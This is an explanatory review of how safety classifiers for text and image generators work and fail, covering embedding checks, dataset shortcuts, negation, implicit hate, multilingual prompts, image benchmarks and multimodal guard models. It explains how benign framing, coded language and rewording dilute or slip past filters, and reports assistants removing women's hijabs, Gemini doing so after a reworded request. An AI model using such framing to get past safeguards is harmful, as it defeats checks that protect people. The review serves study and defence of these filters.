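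Results varied more across individual datasets. When a dataset's source was left out of training, the classifier caught 90.8% of one set of direct harmful requests but only 42.8% of another, and it flagged 17.4% of a set of ordinary business emails. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same vectors 89.1% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples and removing the directions that identify a dataset, but none closed the gap.

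These were internal vectors, not sentence embeddings, so the exact numbers don't transfer to Reflex-Guard. But Fomin also found that text embeddings were more alike within a dataset (average similarity 0.635) than across datasets (0.545), so sentence embeddings also carry traces of their source. It is less clear how much of the drop comes from these traces. Removing 14 features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts hardly changed the AUC, apparently because other features could take their place.

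A check on Arabic prompts shows a similar drop with ordinary text embeddings. In *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier on OpenAI embeddings for a public competition. On the development set, where 80% of prompts were unsafe, the classifier labelled 96% of prompts correctly, catching 97% of the unsafe ones and passing 88% of the safe ones.

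The final test set was half safe and half unsafe, and the classifier did much worse on it. The new mix can explain only part of the drop, because accuracy would have been 92.5% if the classifier had kept the same two rates. AlDahoul and Zaki switched to another method, which finds the five known unsafe prompts closest to a new one and blocks it if their average cosine distance (one minus the similarity) is below 0.45. This method reached 84.7% accuracy. They presumably switched because logistic regression scored even lower than that, so the prompts themselves must have changed too.

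### Why framing hides intent

When a check averages token vectors, surrounding text can dilute a short harmful request. For a linear classifier, and leaving aside the step that scales the embedding to length one, the effect is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of tokens that belong to the harmful request, z₁ the raw score of that request alone and z₂ the raw score of the rest. The whole prompt then has the raw score

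z = s × z₁ + (1 − s) × z₂

Suppose the request alone has a raw score of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, and the context alone has −5, or less than 0.01. If the request makes up a quarter of the prompt, then

z = 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−5) = −3

The final score is 0.05, so the check passes the prompt at a threshold of 0.25 but would block it at 0.03. If the same amount of meaningless text with a raw score of 0 replaces the context, the total becomes 0.75 and the final score 0.68, so the check blocks the prompt at either threshold.

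This toy case resembles the real results. Lengthening a prompt with meaningless text does limited damage to detection, because that text doesn't pull the embedding towards the harmless side. Text about a lesson or a research project does pull it that way, since many harmless prompts contain similar text. Ahmed and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which framing moves the embedding into a region between the harmful and harmless clusters.

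The arithmetic applies only loosely to Reflex-Guard. The version in the framing test used decision trees, and its encoder probably summarizes a prompt with the first token's vector rather than an average. But that vector still has to represent the whole prompt in 384 numbers, so the surrounding text can obscure a short request. Cross-attention, as in Latent Guard, should reduce this effect. An operator could also check each sentence separately, but the check would then lose the context that makes some alarming sentences harmless.

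Some missed prompts contain no harmful part to dilute. "Write a reference for my former assistant" and "write a reference from my former boss" should have similar embeddings, because both are about jobs and references. But the first is a normal task for a manager, while the second may be a request for a forgery.

Encoders learn mostly about topic because of their training data. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the usual data: questions matched with relevant documents, sentences matched with paraphrases, and pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. An encoder can do well on nearly all of it by recognizing shared subject matter and literal meaning. Very little of it rewards an encoder for separating two texts that say similar things for different reasons.

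Sun and colleagues also tested encoders on seven datasets about implied meaning, political stance and social bias. A baseline that uses only a text's words, not their order, averaged 62.2%. BGE-Base, one of the smaller encoders tested but larger than its relative in Reflex-Guard, averaged 67.1%. The best encoder, built from a large language model, averaged 75.2%. The researchers call such gains marginal, which seems fair for the small encoders but too harsh for the large ones. On questions about what a speaker implies, the best encoder scored 80.3% and the baseline 56.5%. The researchers suggest that encoders do better when particular words or phrases tend to accompany the implied meaning.

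Sun and colleagues argue that embeddings often determine what later stages receive, in response to the objection that embeddings should stay fast and simple and leave interpretation to language models. The same concern applies to safety checks. If a service sends only suspicious prompts to a slower guard model, a framed prompt with a score of 0.05 may never reach it.

### Word order and negation

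Word order and small words such as "not" can reverse the purpose of a request. "A letter from me to my doctor" is ordinary correspondence, but "a letter from my doctor to me", which uses the same words, could be a fake sick note. Posting a neighbour's photo "with her permission" differs by one word from posting it "without her permission". A check that judges mainly by topic would have trouble telling the phrases in either pair apart.

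The best-known evidence comes from models that match text with images. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed models a picture with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would give 50%. CLIP, the encoder pair used in several of the checks described earlier, chose the right caption 56% of the time for spatial relations and 61% for verbs. When the test swapped the objects' properties, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door", CLIP scored 62%. Another model, BLIP, reached 88% on properties, so the weakness isn't equally severe in all models.

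Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to contrastive training, in which a model learns to pick the right caption for an image out of a batch. The captions in a batch usually describe different scenes, so a model can succeed just by recognizing the objects. When they shuffled the words in the captions, most models found the right images nearly as often. Training improved when they added captions with the words in the wrong order and images of very similar scenes. Latent Guard's safe rewrites are a similar remedy.

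*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of negation with about 79,000 examples. In one part, a model chooses among four descriptions that differ in what they affirm or deny. CLIP's best score was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On one set of images, it answered 82% of questions correctly when the right description affirmed something and 3% when it denied something. Models with up to 632 million parameters did no better than one with 86 million. Further training on millions of captions that contained negations helped.

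Later work suggests that the problem with negation persists. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that answer questions about images and found that they performed substantially worse when the questions contained a negation. As models got larger, performance first fell and then rose. *Bi-MCQ* (January 2026) still described negation as an unresolved problem for models that process text and images.

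None of these studies tested a safety check, so they suggest that such checks may miss some prompts but don't measure how often. They apply more directly to checks that compare an image with a text concept in CLIP's shared space, as the original Stable Diffusion checker appears to do, than to checks on text alone. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP loses information about structure when it compares text with images, but not within text or within images. A classifier on the text embedding may therefore be able to use word-order information that a comparison with an image would miss.

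Negation looks like the more serious concern for text checks. Alhamoud and colleagues examined caption embeddings and found that CLIP-type models often give "a dog" and "no dog" nearly identical ones. A concept-list check with this weakness would tend to wrongly flag a request for a battle scene "with no blood". It could also miss a request that is harmful because of the word "without". Reflex-Guard uses a different encoder, trained on text, and Ahmed and colleagues report no test of word order or negation.

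### Tests on implied hate

Researchers studied implied harm in hateful posts before they studied it in prompts for AI systems, and two datasets shaped that work. Latent Hatred, from 2021, has 22,056 tweets from extremist groups in the United States, according to *When to Invoke* (2026). It labels 6,346 of them as implicit hate and pairs each with a plain statement of what the writer meant. ToxiGen, from 2022, has about 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups. ToxiGen's creators gave the language model GPT-3 examples written by people and had it produce more, according to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025). *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the statements avoid slurs and profanity and appear polite, so a word list has little to match.

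Both datasets are old, and ToxiGen reflects the style of a 2020 language model. Researchers still use them, for instance to audit filters on the streaming service Twitch. But *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, points out that earlier tests of Google's Perspective API moderation service left out implicit hate.

General-purpose embeddings do poorly on Latent Hatred. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the word baseline scored 59.6%, BGE-Base 62.9% and the best encoder 67.1%. Results improve when researchers train the encoder on the task. Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) did this with four recent encoders in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, using only the implicit posts as examples of hate. The encoder with the highest overall score still missed 26% of implicit hate, and 26% of the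 posts it flagged were not hateful. Another missed 20%, but 31% of the posts it flagged were not hateful.

Training the encoder mattered most on unfamiliar data. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained on Latent Hatred and tested on ToxiGen. Their largest encoder had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text) of 84.8, against 64.5 for the best earlier method. When they left the encoder unchanged and trained only a classifier on top, as in Reflex-Guard, the score was 76.6. On a third dataset, whose writers tried to fool a classifier, the version with a trained encoder scored 72.6, compared with 90.4 when it had trained on posts from that dataset.

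Many of the remaining errors came from missing background knowledge. One hateful post, for example, made sense only to readers who knew what the "alt-right" was. Giving an older classifier a paragraph of context written by a language model raised its macro F1 only from 77.1 to 77.3. The encoder-based classifier was also very sensitive to group names. It gave "They are stupid" a score of 0.41, but the same insult scored between 0.53 and 0.69 when it named a racial, religious or sexual group. Some sensitivity is reasonable because hate speech has a target, but the classifier also tended to flag harmless posts about immigration or Jewish people.

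Hateful posts are an imperfect stand-in for prompts. A post harms people when they read it, so its implied meaning is in the text or in what readers know, but the harm in a prompt often depends on what the user will do with the answer. If embeddings miss a fifth of implied hate after training on that task, a general safety check probably won't do better on implied intent, though these datasets don't measure how much worse it would do.

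### Prompts in other languages

An encoder trained on little text in a language may embed that language poorly, which could make safety checks less reliable outside English. The evidence on whether chatbots are less safe outside English is mixed. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of commercial models on 315 prompts in each of ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. They use "guardrails" to mean the models' own refusals, not separate classifiers.

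A raw failure rate mixes several causes, so they used a statistical model from educational testing, which treats each AI model as a student and each prompt as an exam question:

P(safe response) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the squeezing function from logistic regression. In the first bracket, θ is the AI model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ adjusts for the language. In the second, which describes difficulty, β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how hard the language is overall, and τ is how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict. The factor α reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

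In 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. These included all 16 Grok configurations, whose failure rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. Grok failed to understand the prompt in only 2.2% of cases, so its refusals in other languages were mostly real.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ambiguous prompts account for the gaps between languages. They had a language model rate each prompt from clearly harmful to harmless and found no significant correlation between the ratings and τ. Ambiguity may still make prompts harder to judge in general, but it doesn't seem to explain why a prompt would be riskier in Thai than in English. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few bad translations had large effects. One mistranslation changed an instruction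 about hot-wiring a car into an instruction about warming it.

The rating model also judged 45 of the 315 prompts in the MultiJail dataset harmless or mostly harmless, although its creators presented them all as harmful. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

Reflex-Guard's collection includes the Bengali prompts from MultiJail, which Ahmed and colleagues expanded from 315 to 800 by paraphrasing. If the paraphrases kept the original proportions, more than 100 of those 800 "harmful" prompts are mostly harmless, and the test counts flagging them as a success. The researchers don't report a separate score for Bengali, and their collection has no harmless Bengali prompts. Because it uses an English encoder, the check could catch every Bengali prompt simply by flagging any unfamiliar script.

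## How can a prompt for an image imply harm it does not name?

A prompt for an image leaves most of the picture unspecified. For example, "a nurse on a night shift" doesn't give the nurse's age or clothes, the equipment in the room, or whether a patient is in view. The generator fills in the missing details from patterns in its training data, and any of these details can break a rule even if nothing in the prompt's wording does.

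Chance also matters. Most generators start from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. If q is the chance that one picture is unsafe, and the pictures are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe picture among n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each picture generated from a prompt independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 19% for four pictures and 46% for 12. A prompt that looks safe on the first try can therefore produce an unsafe picture on a later one, and a published rate can mean very different things depending on whether researchers counted pictures or prompts.

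In *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, Hao and Srinivasan (2024) use "harm amplification" to describe pictures with harmful content that the prompt did not make explicit. They measure the harm in a picture relative to its prompt. They argue that amplification may be a greater risk than deliberate attacks, because it exposes people to harmful content they never asked for.

### Hints, ambiguity and additions

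A safe-looking prompt can produce an unsafe picture for three reasons. The user may have hinted at the harm, as in a request for a portrait of a colleague with a round red nose and enormous shoes. The prompt may be ambiguous, as with "shots at a wedding", which could mean photographs, drinks or gunfire, and the user may have thought of only one of these. Or the generator may add the harm by itself, which OpenAI called "spurious content". *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) cites an early example from OpenAI in which a user asks for toys and gets pictures of real guns.

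Each cause needs a different remedy. If the user hints at the harm, the hint is evidence of intent, so a better check on the prompt could in principle detect it. If the prompt is ambiguous, the service can ask what the user means or draw the harmless version. If the generator adds the harm, there is no intent to detect and blocking the prompt would penalize an innocent user, so the developer has to change the generator or screen the finished image.

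The causes are often hard to tell apart from a single example, because two users can send the same words with different aims. Most datasets therefore mix the causes.

### ImplicitBench

The best-known early test of unnamed content is ImplicitBench, from 2024. Developers have since replaced the generators it covers, so its rates are history. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Implicit Prompt For Text-To-Image Models*, built it from prompts that hint at a target without naming it:

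| Group | Number of prompts | How the researchers got them | How they judged the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| General symbols, such as landmarks, foods and logos | Over 200 | GPT-4 described each item without naming it | A vision-language model, plus manual checks |
| Celebrities in ten professions | About 300 | GPT-4 described each person without naming them | Face recognition, using five real photographs of each person |
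| Violent, sexual, disturbing or hateful content | Over 2,000 | Real users' prompts from the website Lexica, minus any that contained a word from a forbidden list | Two image classifiers |

They made four pictures per prompt with each of six generators: three versions of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3.

The symbols group shows that leaving a subject's name out of a prompt does little to stop a generator from drawing it. The six systems drew the right subject for 82% to 89% of these prompts, although the rate for logos was only 36% to 61%.

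The generators produced recognizable likenesses of politicians, actors and athletes more often than of artists and poets, and they succeeded more often with more famous people. The two DALL-E models produced recognizable likenesses less often than the others. They often drew an invented person who fitted part of the description, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI's stricter privacy rules.

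For the remaining group, the share of unsafe pictures depended heavily on who was judging:

| Generator | Flagged by Stable Diffusion's own checker | Flagged by either classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 14% | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 8% | 31% |
| Midjourney | 6% | 27% |
| DALL-E 2 | 7% | 13% |
| DALL-E 3 | 5% | 18% |

Violence probably accounts for much of the gap between the columns. The other classifier found it more often than any other category in every generator's pictures, and Rando and colleagues had reported that Stable Diffusion's checker did not screen for it.

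These rates don't measure how often a filter misses implied intent. The researchers searched Lexica for the four kinds of content and kept the prompts that contained no word on the list, which is all "implicit" means here. Some of these prompts may plainly hint at gore to a human reader, while others may be innocent requests that the generator turned into something unpleasant. The test also covers whole products, so a low rate could come from a good prompt filter, cleaner training data or a generator that is bad at depicting blood.

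According to the paper, Midjourney recognizes subtler implications than the DALL-E models do and refuses those prompts, yet it has the highest rate of unsafe pictures of the three commercial systems. These findings are hard to reconcile, but both could be true if the rate covers only the pictures a system produced, not the prompts it refused.

Yang, Lin and colleagues also found that prompts were more likely to produce an unsafe picture when they contained specialist terms for artistic styles, very detailed descriptions of bodies, or words with several meanings. A user may choose a style term to hint at unsafe content, but the term may also bring in content the user never considered, because the generator learned the style from pictures that contained it.

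### Adversarial Nibbler

Adversarial Nibbler was a public contest to find safe-looking prompts that lead to unsafe images. Its first round ran from July to October 2023 and used DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, so its results also describe older models. Unlike ImplicitBench, it recorded people's judgments of the prompts as well as the images.

A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures. If one was harmful, the participant could submit it with the prompt, label the kind of harm and rewrite the prompt to describe the picture openly. Fourteen professional safety raters reviewed the submissions, with five raters for each pair of prompt and picture. A pair scored highest if all five found the prompt safe and the picture unsafe.

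The site was tried by 214 people, 88 of whom submitted 1,518 pairs. One person supplied more than a third of these, so Quaye and colleagues reduced that person's share in their analysis. Participants tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted about 1,240 of them, or roughly one in ten. If every prompt produced 12 independent pictures, then by the formula above, a failure chance of only 0.9% per picture would produce that rate. The estimate is rough because participants were looking for failures and may not have submitted all that they found.

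Participants and raters agreed fairly well on some kinds of harm and hardly at all on others:

| Kind of harm in the picture | Pairs marked by participants | Pairs marked by at least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 38 |

Quaye and colleagues suggest that judgements about stereotypes depend strongly on a person's background and experience.

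For half of the submissions, participants said they had used no particular strategy. In others, they had described harmless things that look like forbidden ones, used coded language, or combined ideas that are each safe on their own. In some cases the generator clearly added the harm, because it ignored a negation in the prompt and drew what the user had ruled out.

The researchers also ran five text classifiers on the prompts and counted a prompt as flagged if any of them gave it a high probability of harm. The classifiers disagreed with the raters on about 41% of prompts. They flagged only 31% of the prompts that the raters had not judged safe, and did worst on coded language and visual resemblance. Classifiers and raters disagreed on only about 14% of the pictures.

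The published percentages also make it possible to work out what happened with the roughly 1,070 pairs whose pictures the raters judged unsafe:

| | Raters found the prompt safe | Raters did not find the prompt safe |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers passed the prompt | 421 | 437 |
| Text classifiers flagged the prompt | 49 | 166 |

The text classifiers passed 858 of these roughly 1,070 prompts, or 80%, but the raters found nothing wrong with about half of those 858. A text classifier that matched the raters exactly would have caught only 603 of the full set, or 56%. The other 44% include prompts where the image generator added the harm, ambiguous prompts, and prompts with hints that the raters missed. The data don't separate these groups.

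The contest's scoring and rating methods affect this estimate. The scoring rewarded prompts that looked safe, so such prompts are far more common in the data than in ordinary use. Raters reviewed each prompt together with its picture, and a gory picture can make an innocent prompt look suspicious in hindsight. A prompt also needed three "safe" votes to count as safe, so the right-hand column includes some prompts that raters were merely unsure about.

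### Newer tests

A 2025 comparison by Yang, Shi and colleagues suggests that text checks still struggle with prompts that people write for image generators. They tested seven checks on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts in seven categories of harm, mixed with an equal number of harmless captions. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), which also uses I2P, describes the prompts in the set as real ones from users. The seven checks were 51% to 59% accurate, while passing everything would have scored 50%. The classifier that Yang, Shi and colleagues attached to the generator's predicted noise scored 91%.

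Part of the problem was the threshold. OpenAI's moderation service usually scored unsafe prompts higher than harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.89, but its accuracy was only 57.5% because it left many unsafe prompts unflagged. If it raised no false alarms, it caught about 15% of the unsafe prompts. A lower threshold would have caught many more. Changing the threshold would have helped Latent Guard less, because its AUC was 0.67.

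As with Reflex-Guard, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources. The harmless prompts are plain photo captions, while image-generator users often write about artists, lighting and style. The predicted-noise classifier might have learned that difference, because it trained on prompts from the same two sources. The test also treats every I2P prompt as unsafe, including any that would normally produce a harmless picture.

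Generators have not clearly become safer. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran the same prompts through 17 openly available generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nine-tenths of the prompts were unsafe or adversarial, so the trend is weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers also point out that more capable generators can draw harmful things more recognizably, which would raise the measured rate even if nobody had weakened the safeguards.

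*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports an October 2026 test of prompts that state the harm. A program rewrote news captions into deliberately unsafe prompts for modern generators, and people judged 1,500 of the resulting pictures. They found harmful content in 89.2% of the pictures for gore prompts, 47.6% for sexual prompts, 46.0% for hate speech, 43.6% for stereotypes and 34.5% for self-harm. These rates are higher than ImplicitBench's, but the two tests used different generators, prompts and judges, so we can't tell from the difference how much leaving the harm unnamed affects safety.

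### When the generator adds the harm

Friedrich and colleagues offer the best evidence on how often a generator adds harm to a safe request. They trained seven versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, which ranged from 0 to 9.6%. Each version made 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of them from safe prompts.

With safe prompts, the image classifier flagged between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures as unsafe, and the share did not rise with the amount of unsafe training data. The researchers attributed this rate to classifier errors. With unsafe prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% for the version trained on no unsafe pictures to 29.2% for the one trained on the most.

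Even after the researchers removed every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the resulting generator's pictures were unsafe across the whole set of prompts. They conclude that a generator can combine parts it learned from safe scenes into harmful ones. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to ignore unsafe content helped more, lowering the rate from 16.6% to 9.6% without this stricter filtering. Later training on entirely safe pictures undid some of the benefit of clean data, perhaps because it made the generator better at drawing realistic scenes of any kind.

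The low average for safe prompts can hide particular prompts that fail repeatedly. *Beyond the Safety Tax* uses 50 short, harmlessly worded prompts that are known to reliably produce nudity in image generators. A text check cannot predict this result from the prompt alone. An operator who knows the generator could block those phrases, but would then also refuse people who want an ordinary picture.

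In June 2026, researchers at the security startup Mindgard reported that ChatGPT had made violent and sexualized pictures from an instruction with no explicit or malicious words, according to Monitor's *ChatGPT samodejno generiral grozljive slike*. OpenAI responded that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). The researchers said the problem persisted after small changes, IBTimes UK reported. Because they were deliberately probing the system, the case shows that ChatGPT can add harmful content the prompt doesn't name, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

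Photo editing tools can also do harm by removing part of a person's appearance. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with generated hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that an AI edit removed Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition from a workplace photograph. BBC Wales then tested several tools and found that they also removed visible differences.

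A person who uploads a portrait to get a better headshot has no harmful aim, so a check for implied intent would not help. An image check for nudity and violence would probably also pass the results, because a woman's hair and clear skin are not indecent. To detect the harm, a check would need to compare the new picture with the original and apply a rule for which changes matter.

### What the policy counts as harm

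A Guardian test in October 2026 shows how much depends on that rule. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave four AI assistants a picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok did so, but both refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit.

Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) quotes explanations in which the assistants treat nudity as the limit. ChatGPT said that the hijab edit affects only what is on the woman's head, but the dress edit would leave her body uncovered. Grok called the hijab edit a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change", and it refused to remove the dress but offered to change it to underwear. Such explanations are weak evidence of how the safeguards work, because a chatbot can produce a plausible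 reason for a decision made on other grounds. But the pattern of edits and refusals is consistent with a rule about exposed skin.

These requests openly named the edit, so there was no implied intent to detect. If a policy doesn't count removing religious dress as harm, a classifier that follows the policy perfectly will pass the request. Better embeddings or a larger guard model wouldn't change that, and a test scored against the same policy wouldn't count it as a miss.

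Gemini's behaviour was different. It first refused, on the ground that it could not alter real people's appearance without their permission. When the reporter reworded the request in terms of the woman's general look, Gemini produced a picture of her with her hair uncovered. Its first answer suggests that Gemini had a rule that covered the edit, but the rule failed when the wording no longer named it. That is much closer to a miss of implied intent, although one exchange can't establish how often it happens. (Claude, which can't edit pictures, answered that it would not remove the hijab even if it could.)

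It is less clear whether a policy should forbid such edits. For many women who wear a hijab, uncovering their hair in a picture violates their privacy or religious practice, and ChatGPT's answers eventually included this objection. The Guardian ran its test after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament, shared a photograph of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and long dress. It is not clear who made the edit or with what software.

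On the other hand, the portraits in the test were AI-generated, so no real person was exposed, and a woman might want to make the same edit to her own portrait. Whether the edit is acceptable depends on consent, which a service can't confirm from the picture or the request. The service could refuse all such edits, ask whether the user has permission, or apply a stricter rule to photographs of real people. For the last option, it would need to tell real photographs from generated ones.

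When Friedrich and colleagues gave the same generated pictures to four image classifiers, the share flagged as unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. They attribute the spread to differences in policy, coverage and strictness. They also note that a generator designed to block only illegal content can meet that standard and still look unsafe under a broader one.

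## How does a multimodal classifier judge text and images together?

A classifier that judges a text and an image separately can miss harm that comes from their combination. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to prepare and serve the dish in a photograph. The request is harmless if the food is fresh but unsafe if it is spoiled. Asking only for a description of the spoiled dish is harmless.

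Multimodal classifiers follow three main designs. Some score the text and the image separately and merge the scores. Others compute one shared representation of both and score it for each category of harm. Guard models process a written policy along with the text and the image and generate a label.

### Merging separate scores

In the simplest design, one classifier scores the text and another scores the image. The service combines the two scores, for example by adding them or taking the larger one, and blocks the prompt if the result reaches a threshold. An operator can build this from existing services, such as Google's text moderation and Amazon's image moderation. The operator can also replace either classifier without changing the other, and can see which one flagged the prompt.

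To see why merging fails on combined harm, suppose a user uploads a picture of food and asks for a note telling the kitchen to serve it to a certain guest. The guest has either a peanut allergy or a milk allergy, and the picture shows either peanuts or cheese. The note is dangerous if the food matches the allergy and harmless if it doesn't. Nothing in any of the texts or pictures looks alarming, so the classifiers give them all low scores. With some invented scores, the sums are:

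| | Picture of peanuts (0.1) | Picture of cheese (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Guest with a peanut allergy (0.2) | 0.3, harmful | 0.4, harmless |
| Guest with a milk allergy (0.3) | 0.4, harmless | 0.5, harmful |

The operator has to set the threshold at 0.3 or lower to catch both harmful prompts, but that blocks all four prompts. A threshold of 0.5 blocks neither harmless prompt but misses the harmful prompt about peanuts.

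Different scores wouldn't help. Let a₁ and a₂ be the scores of the two texts, and b₁ and b₂ the scores of the two pictures. The harmful pairs add up to

(a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂)

and the harmless pairs add up to

(a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁)

These totals are equal, so no threshold can separate the harmful pairs from the harmless ones. If a threshold θ did, each harmful pair would score at least θ and each harmless pair less than θ, so the harmful total would be at least 2θ and the harmless total less than 2θ. This is true for any scores, so giving the image more weight than the text, or rescaling either score, doesn't change the result.

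Taking the larger score also fails. In the table, the larger score is never above 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 passes all four prompts. At a threshold of 0.3, the system blocks both notes about the milk allergy and passes both notes about the peanut allergy, whatever the picture shows.

The same is true of any rule under which a higher text or image score never lowers the result. Under such a rule, the higher-scoring text paired with the higher-scoring image scores at least as high as any other pair. If that pair is harmless, any threshold that catches the harmful pairs also blocks it. If it is harmful, as in the table, the other harmful pair combines the lower-scoring text with the lower-scoring image. No pair scores below that one, so a threshold low enough to catch it blocks every pair.

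Joining embeddings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a developer puts a text embedding x and an image embedding y end to end and trains a linear classifier on the result. Its raw score is

z = u · x + v · y + b

where u and v hold the weights for the two parts. This is still a text score plus an image score, so the proof applies.

Some combined harm is easier to detect. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, only one of the four combinations is harmful, and adding the image and text scores can isolate it. Spoiled food gets one point, a request to serve it gets one point, anything else gets none, and the threshold is two. But these points measure how hazardous the scene is and whether the user wants to act on it. A typical image classifier is trained to find nudity or gore, so it would probably not give spoiled chicken a high score.

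Zhang and colleagues tested this pattern on two openly available vision-language models, which accept both text and images. They made groups of four prompts by pairing each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with a request to observe and a request to act. They trained linear classifiers on the models' internal vectors and counted how often a classifier ranked the unsafe prompt first in its group. A rule that uses only the text or only the image can't do better than 50%, because the unsafe prompt shares its image with one harmless prompt and its text with another.

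The classifier succeeded on 95.8% of groups when the larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, processed text and image together, and on 93.0% when the model processed them separately and the researchers joined the vectors afterwards. For the smaller SmolVLM2, the figures were 93.0% and 85.9%. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that a model relates the text to the image. The allergy pattern would be a stricter test, because a linear classifier on separately computed vectors cannot solve it.

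### One shared representation

A classifier can solve the allergy problem if it compares the text with the image before it assigns a score. Suppose the vector (1, 0) represents both the peanut allergy and the picture of peanuts, and (0, 1) represents both the milk allergy and the picture of cheese. The dot product of the text and image vectors is 1 for the two harmful pairs and 0 for the two harmless ones, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates them.

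Vision-language models can make such comparisons through attention, much as Latent Guard compares a prompt with a concept. *General Hazard Detection* (2026) describes the usual components. An image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, and a projector converts these into the same format as the language model's token vectors. A tokenizer and an embedding layer turn the text into token vectors. Each layer of the language model then updates the vectors in the combined sequence with information from other tokens.

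The classifier applies logistic regression to a vector from this process, as a text-embedding check can, but with separate weights and a separate bias for each category of harm. An operator can set a separate threshold for each category, so a forum about war films might tolerate a high score for violence but not for self-harm.

Whether a classifier judges text and images together depends on which vector it uses. Many models process the image first and let each token draw only on the tokens before it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that, in this order, the image tokens' vectors are the same whatever the user asks. A classifier that averages those vectors therefore classifies only the image, even though the model has also processed the text. Of the prompt's tokens, only the last has a vector that can reflect both the image and the full request.

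Zhang and colleagues found that scoring a vector Qwen3-VL-8B had already computed took 0.234 milliseconds per request, while a separate safety check with the same model took 95.82 milliseconds. But when they trained a classifier on one benchmark and tested it on another, the AUC was only between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The vectors may contain the right information, but a small classifier may not learn to use it in a way that works on new data.

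### A guard model with a written policy

A multimodal guard model usually has the same components as other vision-language models, but it also receives instructions about what to look for, and it answers in words. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, describe four ingredients in the input to Meta's guard model:

- a numbered list of unsafe categories
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
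- the conversation, including the image
- the format of the answer

The model then generates its answer word by word, as a chatbot would, writing either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the content violates. During training, the researchers randomly removed categories that an example did not violate and shuffled the numbering, so the model would learn to use the list it was given instead of memorizing a fixed one.

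Other guard models, such as Shieldstral, turn the answer into a score. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a report on Google's guard model for images, uses the formula

p = (exp(y/T) + α) / (exp(y/T) + exp(n/T) + 2α)

where y and n are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No". T controls how strongly a difference between them counts, and α pulls the score towards 0.5. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, then with T = 1 and α = 0.1 the score is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75.

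The order of the input also matters. Mistral's model documentation, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, puts the policy before the image and any accompanying text after it. If each token draws only on earlier ones, the image's vectors can reflect the policy but not the accompanying text. The answer comes last, so it can draw on all three.

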